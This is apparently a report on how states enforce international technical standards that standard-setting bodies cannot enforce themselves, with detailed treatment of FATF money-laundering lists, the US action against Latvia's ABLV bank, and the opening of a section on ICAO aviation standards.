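# How States Enforce International Technical Standards When the Standard-Setting Body Cannot

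## What it means for an international body to have no power to enforce

International technical standards are rules that experts from many countries write for fields in which carelessness in one country can hurt people in others. They cover how banks check their customers, how airlines maintain aircraft, how shipowners keep tankers seaworthy and how operators guard nuclear material. A technical body is an international organisation or forum that sets such standards and may also monitor who follows them. Few technical bodies can do much to a government that ignores them. When there is a penalty, other states usually impose it. They may close their markets, publicly name violators, detain ships, refuse exports, freeze assets or, in rare cases, drop bombs. Calls for an international AI institution, including one made in September 2026, raise the same question of who would punish violators.

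Setting a standard means deciding what states or firms should do, monitoring means finding out whether they do it, and enforcement means penalizing them if they don't. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors states by inspecting nuclear sites, and if its board finds a breach, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) points out that the agency can do no more than this. The Council can order trade restrictions, travel bans or asset freezes, but each member state then has to carry these out under its own laws, through officials such as customs officers and bank regulators, and report back.

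### Binding rules and the power to punish

Whether a standard creates a legal duty and whether the body behind it can punish a breach are separate questions, and real cases exist for all four combinations of answers. People often confuse the two questions, and lawyers add to the confusion when they sort rules into "hard" and "soft" law. *The Financial Action Task Force* (Turner, 2015) calls an instrument hard when states adopt it by accepted procedures, its prescriptions are concrete and it carries a strong expectation of enforcement. That definition does not easily fit an unenforced treaty or a universally enforced recommendation.

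The Chemical Weapons Convention is a binding treaty, and the organisation that runs it can punish a member by suspending its rights. It did this to Syria in April 2021, after finding that Syria had continued to use chemical weapons. The penalty was mild. For anything heavier, the organisation has to recommend measures to its members or turn to the Security Council, where Russian vetoes protected Syria.

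**Some treaties are binding, but no international body can punish violations.** The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has 187 parties but no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a covert weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the programme employed over 50,000 people. Other governments learned its scale from two defectors.

**A body can punish states even when its terms are not binding.** The International Monetary Fund (IMF) attaches economic conditions to its loans. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) cites this "conditionality" as a power the Fund acquired by interpreting its own founding agreement. The Fund does not treat its loan programmes as international agreements, so a government that misses a target breaks no treaty, but the Fund can still withhold the next instalment.

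The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, is a forum where exporting states agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) that each should control. The lists are not binding. Each state decides whether and how to apply them, and the forum cannot punish a state that doesn't. Members decide by consensus and have no procedure for expelling anyone, so Russia remained a member after invading Ukraine and held up changes to the lists. Other members wrote new controls outside the forum.

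Neither question settles how much pressure there is to follow a standard. The recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the main standard-setter on money laundering, are not legally binding, but Turner credits them with considerable success in bringing national laws into line.

### What states can do, and in whose company

In rough order of severity, states have these tools:

- **Private complaint.** A government raises the breach in a letter or a closed meeting. The cost is embarrassment in front of a few officials.
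- **Public listing.** A body or a state publishes the names of jurisdictions it judges deficient. Much of the damage comes from third parties, such as banks and investors who now see the place as risky.
- **Conditional market access.** A state lets in foreign firms, ships, aircraft or products only if they, or their home government, meet the standard.
- **Refusal to export.** A supplier of a controlled technology withholds it from buyers who will not accept its conditions.
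- **Sanctions.** States cut trade, freeze assets or ban travel, often well beyond the field in which the breach took place.
- **Force.** States seize or destroy the thing in dispute.

The order is only rough, because a small exporter may suffer more from losing its main market than a large state does from asset freezes.

Most of these tools work differently depending on how many states use them. Multilateral enforcement, in which many states act on a joint decision, has the most legitimacy and leaves the target few ways around it. But it requires agreement, which the Syrian case shows is easy to block. In bilateral enforcement, two governments, such as a supplier and a buyer of reactor fuel, write the standard into an agreement between them. This turns a voluntary guideline into a contractual duty, though only for that buyer. Unilateral enforcement, in which one state acts alone, is the quickest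 and needs nobody's consent, but the target must want something the enforcing state controls. The United States, for example, has used two domestic statutes, the Pelly and Packwood-Magnuson amendments, to threaten countries with the loss of American trade or fishing rights if they undermine fishery and wildlife agreements.

Scholars disagree about how far to welcome enforcement by individual states. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that the legitimacy of unilateral sanctions as a way to enforce treaties is "deeply suspect", because only major powers can impose them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) quote that objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, but suspect that the most effective enforcement is decentralised and does not require every signatory to act together. Both views can be right, because enforcement can be effective without being legitimate.

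### When a state complies and when another state punishes

A simple model covers most of what follows. Let C be what it costs a government to comply: inspectors' salaries, lost business, a weapon forgone. Let L be the loss it suffers if others punish it, and p the probability that they do. Leaving aside habit and conscience, the government complies when

p × L > C.

Suppose a government loses 4 by complying and would lose 10 if punished. It complies if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 40 percent. For punishment to happen, monitors must detect the breach and other states must respond. If monitors catch nine breaches in ten but other states act on only a third of those they hear about, the chance of punishment is 30 percent, the expected loss is 3, and the government cheats. Perfect monitoring would raise the expected loss only to about 3.3, so the government would still cheat unless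 other states responded more often.

Whether they respond depends on a second inequality. Write G for what a state gains when a violator is punished and K for what the punishing costs it in lost trade, diplomatic trouble or soldiers. A state acts when

G > K.

Punishing a violator might bring each of ten states a benefit of 3 but impose a burden of 5 on whoever does it. The combined benefit would be 30, but a state acting alone would lose 2, so none acts. This is the free-rider problem in enforcement, where every state prefers that another act. Splitting the burden equally would leave each state 2.5 ahead, but each knows it would do better still by withholding its 0.5 while the other nine go ahead.

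Suppose one of the ten is instead a large state that gains 8 from punishing a breach and loses 5 by doing so. It acts alone because it comes out 3 ahead, and the other nine gain 3 each without contributing. Much unilateral enforcement has this structure. Which breaches are punished then depends on the large state's interests. A breach goes unpunished if punishing it would bring the large state only 4, even if the other nine would gain 27 between them. The target can also stop the punishment if it can retaliate and raise the large state's loss from 5 to 9. And when the large state is itself the violator, no one in the model acts.

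The gain from punishing varies by field. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, an article that compares accountability mechanisms across regimes, contrasts trade with human rights. States exchange concessions in a trade agreement, so a state whose exporters lose out has its own reason to bring a claim. Human rights agreements involve no such exchange, and no government loses money when another mistreats its own citizens. In the model, G is therefore high for at least one state in trade and close to zero for every state in human rights.

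The more a treaty requires of states, the more punishment is needed to enforce it. Downs and colleagues show this with a model of two states that would each set tariffs at 100 percent without a treaty. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for some number of periods. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Deeper cuts need longer punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit. With their parameters, even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut deeper than 37.19 percent. The exact limit depends on those parameters, but the general relationship does not. The penalty has to match what the cheating state stood to gain, but it need not resemble the offence or equal the harm to the victim. By this logic, closing a market can be a sensible response to lax bank supervision.

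### Why states comply: the dispute

Some scholars dispute the model's starting assumption. Chayes and Chayes argue that no one can measure how often states keep their agreements. They ask how one should weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Researchers therefore have to choose a working assumption, and Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally tend to comply.

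States' reasons for complying with treaties are mostly about how governments run. Weighing the pros and cons afresh for every decision takes up officials' time, and bureaucracies follow rules by default, so an official who proposes an open breach has a hard case to make. States also negotiate the treaties they sign, often for years, and shape them to fit their interests. Finally, breaking a promise makes an act more serious. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence with no treaty in place, the United States would have responded in some limited way, but building one in breach of the 1972 treaty would have put the whole relationship at risk.

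If states mostly mean to comply, breaches need another explanation. The Chayeses attribute them to ambiguous treaty language, governments that lack the money or staff to do what they promised, and social or economic changes outside anyone's control. The remedies are then technical and financial help, better ways of settling disputes, and openness about what each state is doing. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Political scientists call this approach the managerial, or management, school.

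The argument from consent is weaker for technical standards than for treaties. A state that helped to write a rule has probably made sure the rule is one it can accept, but many states under pressure to follow technical standards did not help to write them. By Turner's count, the FATF had 34 member states in 2014, while its work covered more than 190 jurisdictions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, the main proponents of the enforcement school, accept that states usually comply well with treaties and that enforcement is rare, but they dispute what this shows. They describe a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has not noticed that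 her own district's orchestras switched to easier pieces. States choose their treaties much as orchestras choose their programmes, and a high rate of compliance may only show that they agreed to do what they would have done anyway. The measure that matters is a treaty's depth, which is how far it moves states from what they would have done without it.

Their evidence is suggestive. The 1972 interim agreement between Washington and Moscow on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and its successor, SALT II, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, where the rules did become more demanding, enforcement grew with them. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the losing party could veto a ruling, and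 members used sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), authorises retaliation unless every member objects. The United States later weakened this system by blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which had too few judges to hear cases from December 2019. Some breaches also look deliberate. Japan built a cruiser, the *Atago*, that exceeded its announced size by 20 percent while the country was bound by the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. Neither ambiguous wording nor lack of capacity explains a false announcement.

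The argument is weakest for arms treaties that required deep cuts but made no provision for punishment, such as the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts reflect the decline of the Soviet system more than the effect of the treaties. That is plausible for the treaties of the early 1990s but less so for the 1987 treaty, which the Soviet Union signed while still intact. They also admit that their estimates of depth are crude, since nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty.

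The two schools are largely looking at different kinds of breach. A poor state with four aviation inspectors needs training and money, and closing foreign airports to its airlines will not by itself give it more inspectors. A financial centre that makes its money from lax rules is breaching the standard deliberately. It is hard to tell the two apart from outside, because a government that does not want to comply has every reason to claim that it cannot.

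*Outcasting* (2011), by Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro of Yale Law School, argues that law has often worked without police. It responds to sceptics who have long said that international law is hardly law because no police force stands behind it. Hathaway and Shapiro use "outcasting" to mean that a community denies a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation that its other members enjoy. Medieval Iceland had courts but no executive, so when a court declared a man an outlaw, everyone else was responsible for shunning him. The medieval church used excommunication in the same way. Modern examples include the WTO, which permits an injured member to withdraw trade concessions from the offender, and the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

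Outcasting suits technical standards because a technical body's members usually control something that outsiders want, such as airports, dollar accounts or reactor parts. It works only if the members can withhold the benefit from one state without reducing it for the rest, which is possible with landing rights but not with a stable climate. The target must also value what it would lose, so a state that already trades with almost nobody has little to fear.

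### Which treaties achieve their aims

Good compliance does not prove that a rule works. Chayes and Chayes mention in a footnote that the whaling states kept fully to their commission's quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) used methods from medical research to examine treaties' results directly. They searched some 24,000 records, one of the team told the science magazine Nautilus, and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to pool, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

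The team converted each result to a z-statistic, an estimated effect divided by its standard error, so that outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour rates could be compared on one scale. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect overall. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments may sign for the diplomatic reward, knowing that little will happen if they violate the treaty.

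Among treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. This fits poorly with the managerial school's emphasis on transparency, but another finding supports the school. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force, which suggests that negotiation and peer pressure have some effect before any legal duty exists. Treaties from smaller forums also seemed to do better.

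These results deserve some caution because they cover only 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers do not pick the treaties they study at random. A z-statistic grows with sample size as well as effect size, so the pooled figures are better evidence of whether a treaty had a detectable effect than of how much good it did. States may also write penalties into treaties they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is, or into those they are most tempted to break, which would make it look less effective. Poirier and Hoffman say that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms. That claim goes further than their evidence supports, since by their own account many existing treaties have had too little rigorous study to show an effect either way.

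It is also unclear how severe "enforcement" has to be. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's previously published protocol, put legal penalties and fines in the same category as "naming and shaming". Poirier and Hoffman's examples are financial sanctions and expulsion. The pooled result therefore gives little guidance on whether a public list would be enough on its own. The review also covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it excludes non-binding standards and any two-party agreement that gives them force. Evidence on those has to come from the history of particular regimes.

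## Money laundering: the Financial Action Task Force and its lists

Money laundering means passing criminal proceeds through banks, companies or property until their origin is hard to trace. The G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write common rules against it, and its members later extended the rules to cover terrorist financing and the financing of weapons programmes. Under these rules, known as the forty Recommendations, governments should make laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and ensure that investigators can find out who owns a company.

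FATF has a small secretariat in Paris and is not based on a treaty. Its members stated in its mandate that they were creating no legal rights or obligations. FATF (2026) lists 38 member jurisdictions, including Russia, whose membership is suspended. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to most of the rest of the world. Two public lists give the Recommendations their force.

### From evaluation to blacklist

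A listing usually starts with a mutual evaluation, in which officials from other governments study a country's laws, visit it and grade it in two ways. For technical compliance, they mark each Recommendation compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they rate the country high, substantial, moderate or low on each of eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers. Countries with weak results go into "enhanced follow-up" and must report more often.

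Countries with very weak results go to a review group that decides whether to recommend listing. In the round of evaluations that produced most of today's listings, any one of these results was enough:

- twenty or more Recommendations marked partially compliant or non-compliant;
- three or more such marks among six core Recommendations, on the crimes of laundering and terrorist financing, freezing terrorist assets, customer checks, record-keeping and suspicious-transaction reports;
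- low effectiveness on six or more of the eleven outcomes;
- low or moderate effectiveness on nine or more, with at least two of them low.

A member or regional body could also nominate a country because of the threat it posed. Pakistan went onto the grey list in 2018 after the United States and several European governments pushed for it.

A country that crosses a threshold normally gets a year to fix the worst faults. If it fails, its ministers agree to an action plan with deadlines, and FATF adds the country to its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", the grey list. According to FATF's *grey list* statement (2026), a grey-listed government has promised to reform. The country comes off the list after completing the plan and passing an on-site visit. In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to prioritise reviews of its own members, high-income countries and countries with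 financial sectors above $10 billion. The least developed countries stay out of the process unless FATF sees a significant risk there.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) records no additions. Eighteen remain on the list: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. FATF has told Vietnam that FATF will consider "next steps" unless the country shows tangible improvement by February 2027.

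The blacklist, formally "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action", consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks all countries to apply countermeasures to Iran and North Korea. Myanmar was added in October 2022, and FATF asks only for enhanced due diligence there, meaning closer checks on who a customer is and where the money comes from. FATF has said it will consider countermeasures against Myanmar if the country makes no further progress by February 2027.

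### Who applies the pressure

Governments carry out the countermeasures. For North Korea these include cutting ties with its banks, closing their branches and subsidiaries, and limiting dealings with North Korean people and companies, according to VOA's *Financial crime watchdog keeps North Korea on blacklist, urges countermeasures*. Each government must write these steps into its own law. British law, for example, refers directly to FATF's blacklist, so a bank in London must apply enhanced checks to anyone established in a country on it. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that this duty also covered grey-listed countries until an amendment took effect on 30 June this year.

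This channel is severe but reaches only three countries, all already under heavy sanctions for other reasons. North Korea has been on the list for sixteen consecutive years. FATF's members have few further penalties to impose on a government that has already lost most of its access to foreign banks.

The second channel works through banks and investors. It gives the grey list most of its force, since FATF asks for no penalty against grey-listed countries. To send dollars abroad, a bank in Nairobi needs a correspondent account, which is an account at a larger bank that can make the payment for it. Suppose the account earns the larger bank $100,000 a year and the extra checks after a grey-listing cost $120,000. The larger bank will close the account, even if it thinks the Kenyan bank is honest. Fines can also be far larger than the fees. TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in the United States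 after it handled more than $400 million for a laundering network without reporting it in time.

Regulators encourage this caution but say they do not require it. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas told firms in its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) to take grey-listing into account in their risk assessments "notwithstanding" that FATF does not call for enhanced checks. American banks have similar advice. A grey-listing does not by itself require them to treat every customer with a link to the country more strictly, but they must be able to justify their view of the risk. Closing the account, which bankers call de-risking, is often the easiest way to do that.

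The political scientist Julia Morse named this channel market enforcement in a 2019 article, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. She argues that it works only if markets trust the body that makes the list and the listed countries are competing for foreign money. The first condition gives FATF a reason to keep politics out of its lists, because a listing puts no financial pressure on a country if banks don't trust the list.

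Some governments also keep their own lists, which are the third channel. The European Union's list of high-risk countries mostly follows FATF's. FATF attaches no mandatory penalty to grey-listing, but EU law obliges European banks to apply enhanced checks to every country on the EU list. Countries can also remain on that list after FATF clears them. Monaco, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did, as the Ukrainian finance site Minfin noted in *FATF виключила Монако та ще три країни із «сірого списку»* (2026). The EU list covers only countries outside the Union, so Bulgaria, an EU member, never appeared on it during its three years on the grey list.

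The American equivalent is more precise and much harsher. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets the Treasury declare a foreign country, bank or type of transaction to be "of primary money laundering concern". The Treasury can then choose among five special measures. Four make American banks keep records or collect information. The fifth bars them from holding correspondent accounts for the target, which shuts it out of the dollar system. The Treasury needs no conviction and no agreement from FATF or anyone else. FATF does not object to such action in principle, since its Recommendation 19 asks countries to be able to apply countermeasures when FATF calls for them and also "independently of any call".

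### The United States and ABLV

ABLV was Latvia's third-largest bank in early 2018, and much of its business came from companies in Russia, Ukraine and other former Soviet states. Many were shell companies, with no staff or trade of their own. Latvia was not on any FATF list. Its regulator had fined ABLV about €3.2 million in 2016 for weak controls, but the fine was too small to change a business that depended on such customers.

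On 13 February 2018 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) published a finding under Section 311. FinCEN alleged that ABLV's managers had made money laundering a pillar of the bank's business and bribed Latvian officials, and that some customers had links to North Korea's missile programme. It proposed the fifth measure and gave the public sixty days to comment. American banks had no legal duty to cut ABLV off until FinCEN issued a final rule.

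Customers withdrew about €600 million within days of the announcement, and ABLV's partners stopped handling its dollar payments. On 18 February the Latvian regulator froze the bank's payments at the request of the European Central Bank, which declared ABLV failing or likely to fail five days later. ABLV's shareholders voted to wind it up on 26 February, thirteen days after the announcement, when the comment period still had weeks to run.

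Latvia then changed its banking model. In the spring of 2018 parliament banned banks from serving the riskiest kinds of shell company. Foreigners' share of bank deposits fell from about 40 percent at the end of 2017 to about 20 percent a year later. MONEYVAL, the regional body that evaluates Latvia, published a critical report that summer, which put the country at risk of being grey-listed. The government responded with a second round of laws in 2019, which replaced the regulator's leadership and gave it a clearer duty to fight laundering. By early 2020 MONEYVAL had rated Latvia compliant or largely compliant on all forty Recommendations, and in February FATF decided not to list it.

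It is hard to tell how much of this came from the American action. MONEYVAL's inspectors had visited in November 2017, before FinCEN acted, and Latvian banks had already begun to lose foreign deposits. But the speed of the change in 2018 owes a great deal to ABLV. Every other bank in Riga with a similar customer base could see that it might be next, and the government could see that its own supervision had not protected anyone. FATF could not have delivered such a shock, but its procedure then gave the reforms a deadline and a checklist that defined what would count as enough.

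Latvia was also unusually easy to pressure. It is a small NATO member next to Russia and relies on the United States for its security, so defying the Treasury would have harmed more than its banking interests. The United States gave up very little by acting. Some of the harm fell on depositors and staff who had no part in any laundering, and ABLV closed before its managers could contest the allegations. FBME, a Tanzanian-registered bank that operated mainly in Cyprus, did sue over a Section 311 rule. In 2015 an American judge temporarily blocked the rule because of how the Treasury had made it, but the Treasury reissued it and eventually won.

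### What a grey-listing costs

The most widely quoted estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Listed countries differ from others in many ways that also affect investment, so Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to select, from a long list of economic and political variables, those that predict either capital flows or listing, and then controlled for them. They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. In separate estimates, direct investment fell by about 3 percent of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9 percent and other flows, mainly bank lending, by 3.6 percent.

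A later study from the Inter-American Development Bank found a much smaller effect. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, and countries recovered 40 to 70 percent of the loss after they came off the list.

Some of the confusion between the two estimates arises because the IMF uses annual GDP and the development bank uses quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter, the IMF figure implies a loss of $7.6 billion in a year, while the development bank's range implies a loss of $325 million to $650 million in a quarter. If that loss recurs every quarter, it totals $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion over the year, so the IMF estimate is still roughly three to six times as large. If the fall lasts only one quarter, the gap is far wider.

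Several differences in method could explain the remaining disagreement among studies. One is how well they control for political crises. Governments often fail their evaluations during a civil war or a political breakdown, which also drives investors away. A study that controls poorly for this will overstate the losses caused by listing, and no set of published variables captures a political crisis very well. Studies also differ in the period they compare. Banks can read a bad evaluation a year or more before the country is listed, so a study that compares the quarters just before and after the listing will miss money that left early and understate the effect.

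Averages across very different countries can also mislead. In a small financial centre, yearly inflows can be as large as GDP. If nine listed countries each lose 1 percent of GDP and a tenth, a financial centre, loses 33 percent, the average loss is 4.2 percent. That figure is far from the loss in any of the ten, and would be of little use to a finance minister in Nepal.

Other measures show smaller or less certain effects. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. It found that after a country was grey-listed, the number of payments it received from abroad fell by 7 to 10 percent, while the number it sent did not change. This is a loss of existing business and cannot be converted directly into a share of GDP. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres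 and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) covered 126 countries between 1996 and 2014 and found no general stigma from listing. That period includes FATF's first blacklist, which ran from 2000 to 2006 and consisted largely of offshore centres, whose customers may not have minded a reputation for secrecy.

Together, the studies suggest that a country usually loses some foreign money when it is grey-listed. The 7.6 percent figure is best read as the top of the range, and it is too uncertain to use as the expected loss for a typical listed country.

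Morse tested whether governments reform because of the lost money by measuring how long states took to bring their laws against terrorist financing into line with FATF's standard. Listed states moved faster than unlisted ones. She also traced Thailand's case. FATF moved the country to its more serious list in February 2012, and Thai banks, worried about their foreign business, wanted the law changed. Parliament passed a new terrorist-financing act early in 2013, and FATF delisted Thailand that June.

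Two other political scientists, Case-Ruchala and Nance, replicated Morse's analysis and dispute the market explanation. A list could also work in other ways. Ministers dislike seeing their country listed beside Yemen and South Sudan. Finance ministry officials who have wanted a law for years can use the list to get it through parliament. A government may also fear the blacklist, or the EU's list, more than the grey list. Each of these would speed up legislation in listed countries even if banks moved no money.

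Studies of capital flows cannot settle whether listed countries legislate faster because they lose money, since listing could cause both effects independently. The evidence would be stronger if the countries most dependent on foreign lending reformed soonest, and did so after money began to leave. Thailand partly fits that pattern, but it is only one case. Comparisons of listed and unlisted countries also miss governments that, like Latvia's, reform during the year of grace to avoid being listed. If fear of listing prompts much of the reform, these comparisons understate the list's effect.

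### Laws passed for show

FATF has publicly listed more than a hundred jurisdictions since it adopted its present approach, and it has since removed most of them. A government gets off the list by completing its action plan, and passing a law is the quickest part of any plan. FATF reported in a 2022 review of its own record that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent in 2012. It also reported that 52 percent had the necessary laws and structures on company ownership, but only 9 percent were using them effectively.

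In an experiment for *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to company-formation firms in over 180 countries. They asked for an anonymous company, which the Recommendations are meant to prevent. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none at all. Mentioning FATF's rules in the email did not make firms more careful.

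Firms in the traditional tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in the rich countries, and American firms were among the least compliant. Many of the havens had faced years of pressure from FATF and the rich countries. This is good evidence that outside pressure can change firms' behavior as well as the law, at least where registering companies is a main industry and the government fears losing it. It also suggests that FATF's leading members had faced much less of that pressure.

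FATF began grading effectiveness in 2013, partly to deal with paper compliance, and its inspectors now look for prosecutions and confiscations. But these still measure official activity. Nobody has a reliable count of how much money criminals launder, so nobody can say whether the grey list has reduced it. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seize well under 1 percent of criminal proceeds.

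### The cost to poor countries

FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84 percent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries were rated low (The Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). This is unsurprising, because a financial intelligence unit needs analysts and software, which penalties don't supply, and a country such as South Sudan has more urgent uses for both the people and the money.

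Penalties can make the problem worse. When foreign banks close correspondent accounts, migrants' remittances and payments to aid groups become slower and more expensive, and some of the money moves to cash couriers that no regulator monitors. FATF recognises this danger and, in its statements on Myanmar, asks banks not to disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or remittances. But a bank that has decided the country is not worth the trouble has little reason to keep the charities' accounts open.

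The 2024 change in priorities should keep more of the poorest countries off the list in future, though Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen are still on it. At its October 2026 meeting, FATF also agreed to "tailored assessments" for countries with little capacity, so that they can start with the most important reforms (The Tribune, *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*, 2026). With both steps, FATF implicitly concedes that its earlier thresholds caught many countries whose main problem was poverty and which handled little of the world's dirty money.

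### Members that escape

None of the eighteen jurisdictions on the grey list is a member of FATF in its own right. Members can be listed, as Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa have been in recent years. But members decide on listings by consensus, and a large member has many ways to discourage the others from listing it.

On 24 February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FATF suspended Russia, its first suspension of a member. Russia could no longer attend meetings or take part in decisions, but FATF did not put it on either list. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia. In May 2023 Bloomberg reported that Russia had threatened India and other countries with trouble over defence and energy deals unless they helped to block this. China and India are both FATF members, so consensus on blacklisting Russia was always unlikely.

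There is a respectable argument for leaving Russia off. The lists are supposed to reflect how well a country guards against dirty money, and FATF's evaluators judged Russia's defences fairly good in 2019. If members used a list to punish an invasion, banks would have less reason to trust it as a guide to financial risk, and market enforcement depends on that trust. The argument is weaker because FATF also accepts nominations based on the threat a country poses, and Russia has a large trade in sanctions evasion and close dealings with North Korea. Although FATF had not listed Russia, the European Commission adopted a decision in December 2025 adding it to the EU's own list.

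The Commission had been less successful against friendly governments. In February 2019 it proposed an EU list of 23 jurisdictions that included Saudi Arabia and four US territories, including Puerto Rico. The United States and Saudi Arabia objected, and within a month the member states unanimously rejected it.

The United States has been a more direct test of the system. Its long-standing weakness has been in identifying beneficial owners, the people who really own or control a company. A founder could register a company in Delaware without telling any public authority who they were. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) called the resulting gaps serious and rated the country non-compliant on Recommendation 24, which covers companies. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most companies to report their owners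 to FinCEN. One of the act's stated purposes was to bring the country into line with international standards. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the rating to largely compliant.

The improvement did not last. In March 2025, under a new administration, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that FinCEN will also delete what Americans had already reported. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report, and they may leave out their American owners. Banks must still ask corporate customers who owns them, as Mondaq's *FinCEN Ends Corporate Transparency Act Requirement For U.S. Persons* (2026) points out, but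 an investigator tracing a company with no American bank account no longer has a register to consult. A later administration could bring the reporting duty back.

FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that the country scored high or substantial on nine of the eleven outcomes and was compliant or largely compliant on 30 of the 40 Recommendations, two fewer than in 2024. The evaluators criticised the ownership exemption and the lack of comprehensive duties for lawyers, accountants and estate agents. *FATF US evaluation 2026*, by the independent writer Charles Pycraft (2026), reports that ownership transparency received the lowest grade, "low". FATF placed the United States in enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to fix the main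 faults. Thomson still described the US system as solid and in many respects a world leader.

Under FATF's scoring rules, the lenient result is correct. American authorities won 6,441 convictions of individuals for laundering between 2021 and 2025 and recovered more than $18 billion in criminal assets, which few countries could match. The United States was also rated weak on only ten Recommendations, half the number that sent countries to review in the previous round. The bias comes from what the scoring counts. Company ownership is one of eleven outcomes, and Recommendation 24, which covers it, is not among the six core Recommendations. A country can therefore let anyone own a company in secret without coming close to the grey list, provided that it has good police and bank supervisors, which rich countries are much more likely to have than poor ones.

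Even a worse score might not have mattered. Grey-listing works because banks fear losing access to dollars and American customers, and no bank can avoid the United States. Other governments are also unlikely to try countermeasures against it. The United States could close a bank in Riga within two weeks with a proposal that was not yet law. But when it dropped a standard it had pressed on other countries, FATF's members could only ask it to report back.

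## Aviation safety: ICAO standards and the states that close their airspace

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that writes safety rules for international flights. Governments founded it under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a treaty that now has 193 parties. Some proposals for regulating AI use ICAO as a model. The power to ground aircraft and bar airlines belongs to individual governments, not to ICAO. Governments have a more direct reason to act here than against money laundering, because a badly maintained foreign airliner may have their own citizens on board. A state that keeps such an aircraft out gets much of the benefit itself, which makes the free-rider problem weaker in aviation than in most fields.

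### Standards, opt-outs and Article 33

ICAO's standards fill nineteen annexes to the Convention and cover matters such as pilot licensing, maintenance and aircraft design. A council of 36 states adopts them by a two-thirds vote, and a new standard takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's member states object. The annexes also contain recommended practices, which states are only encouraged to follow.

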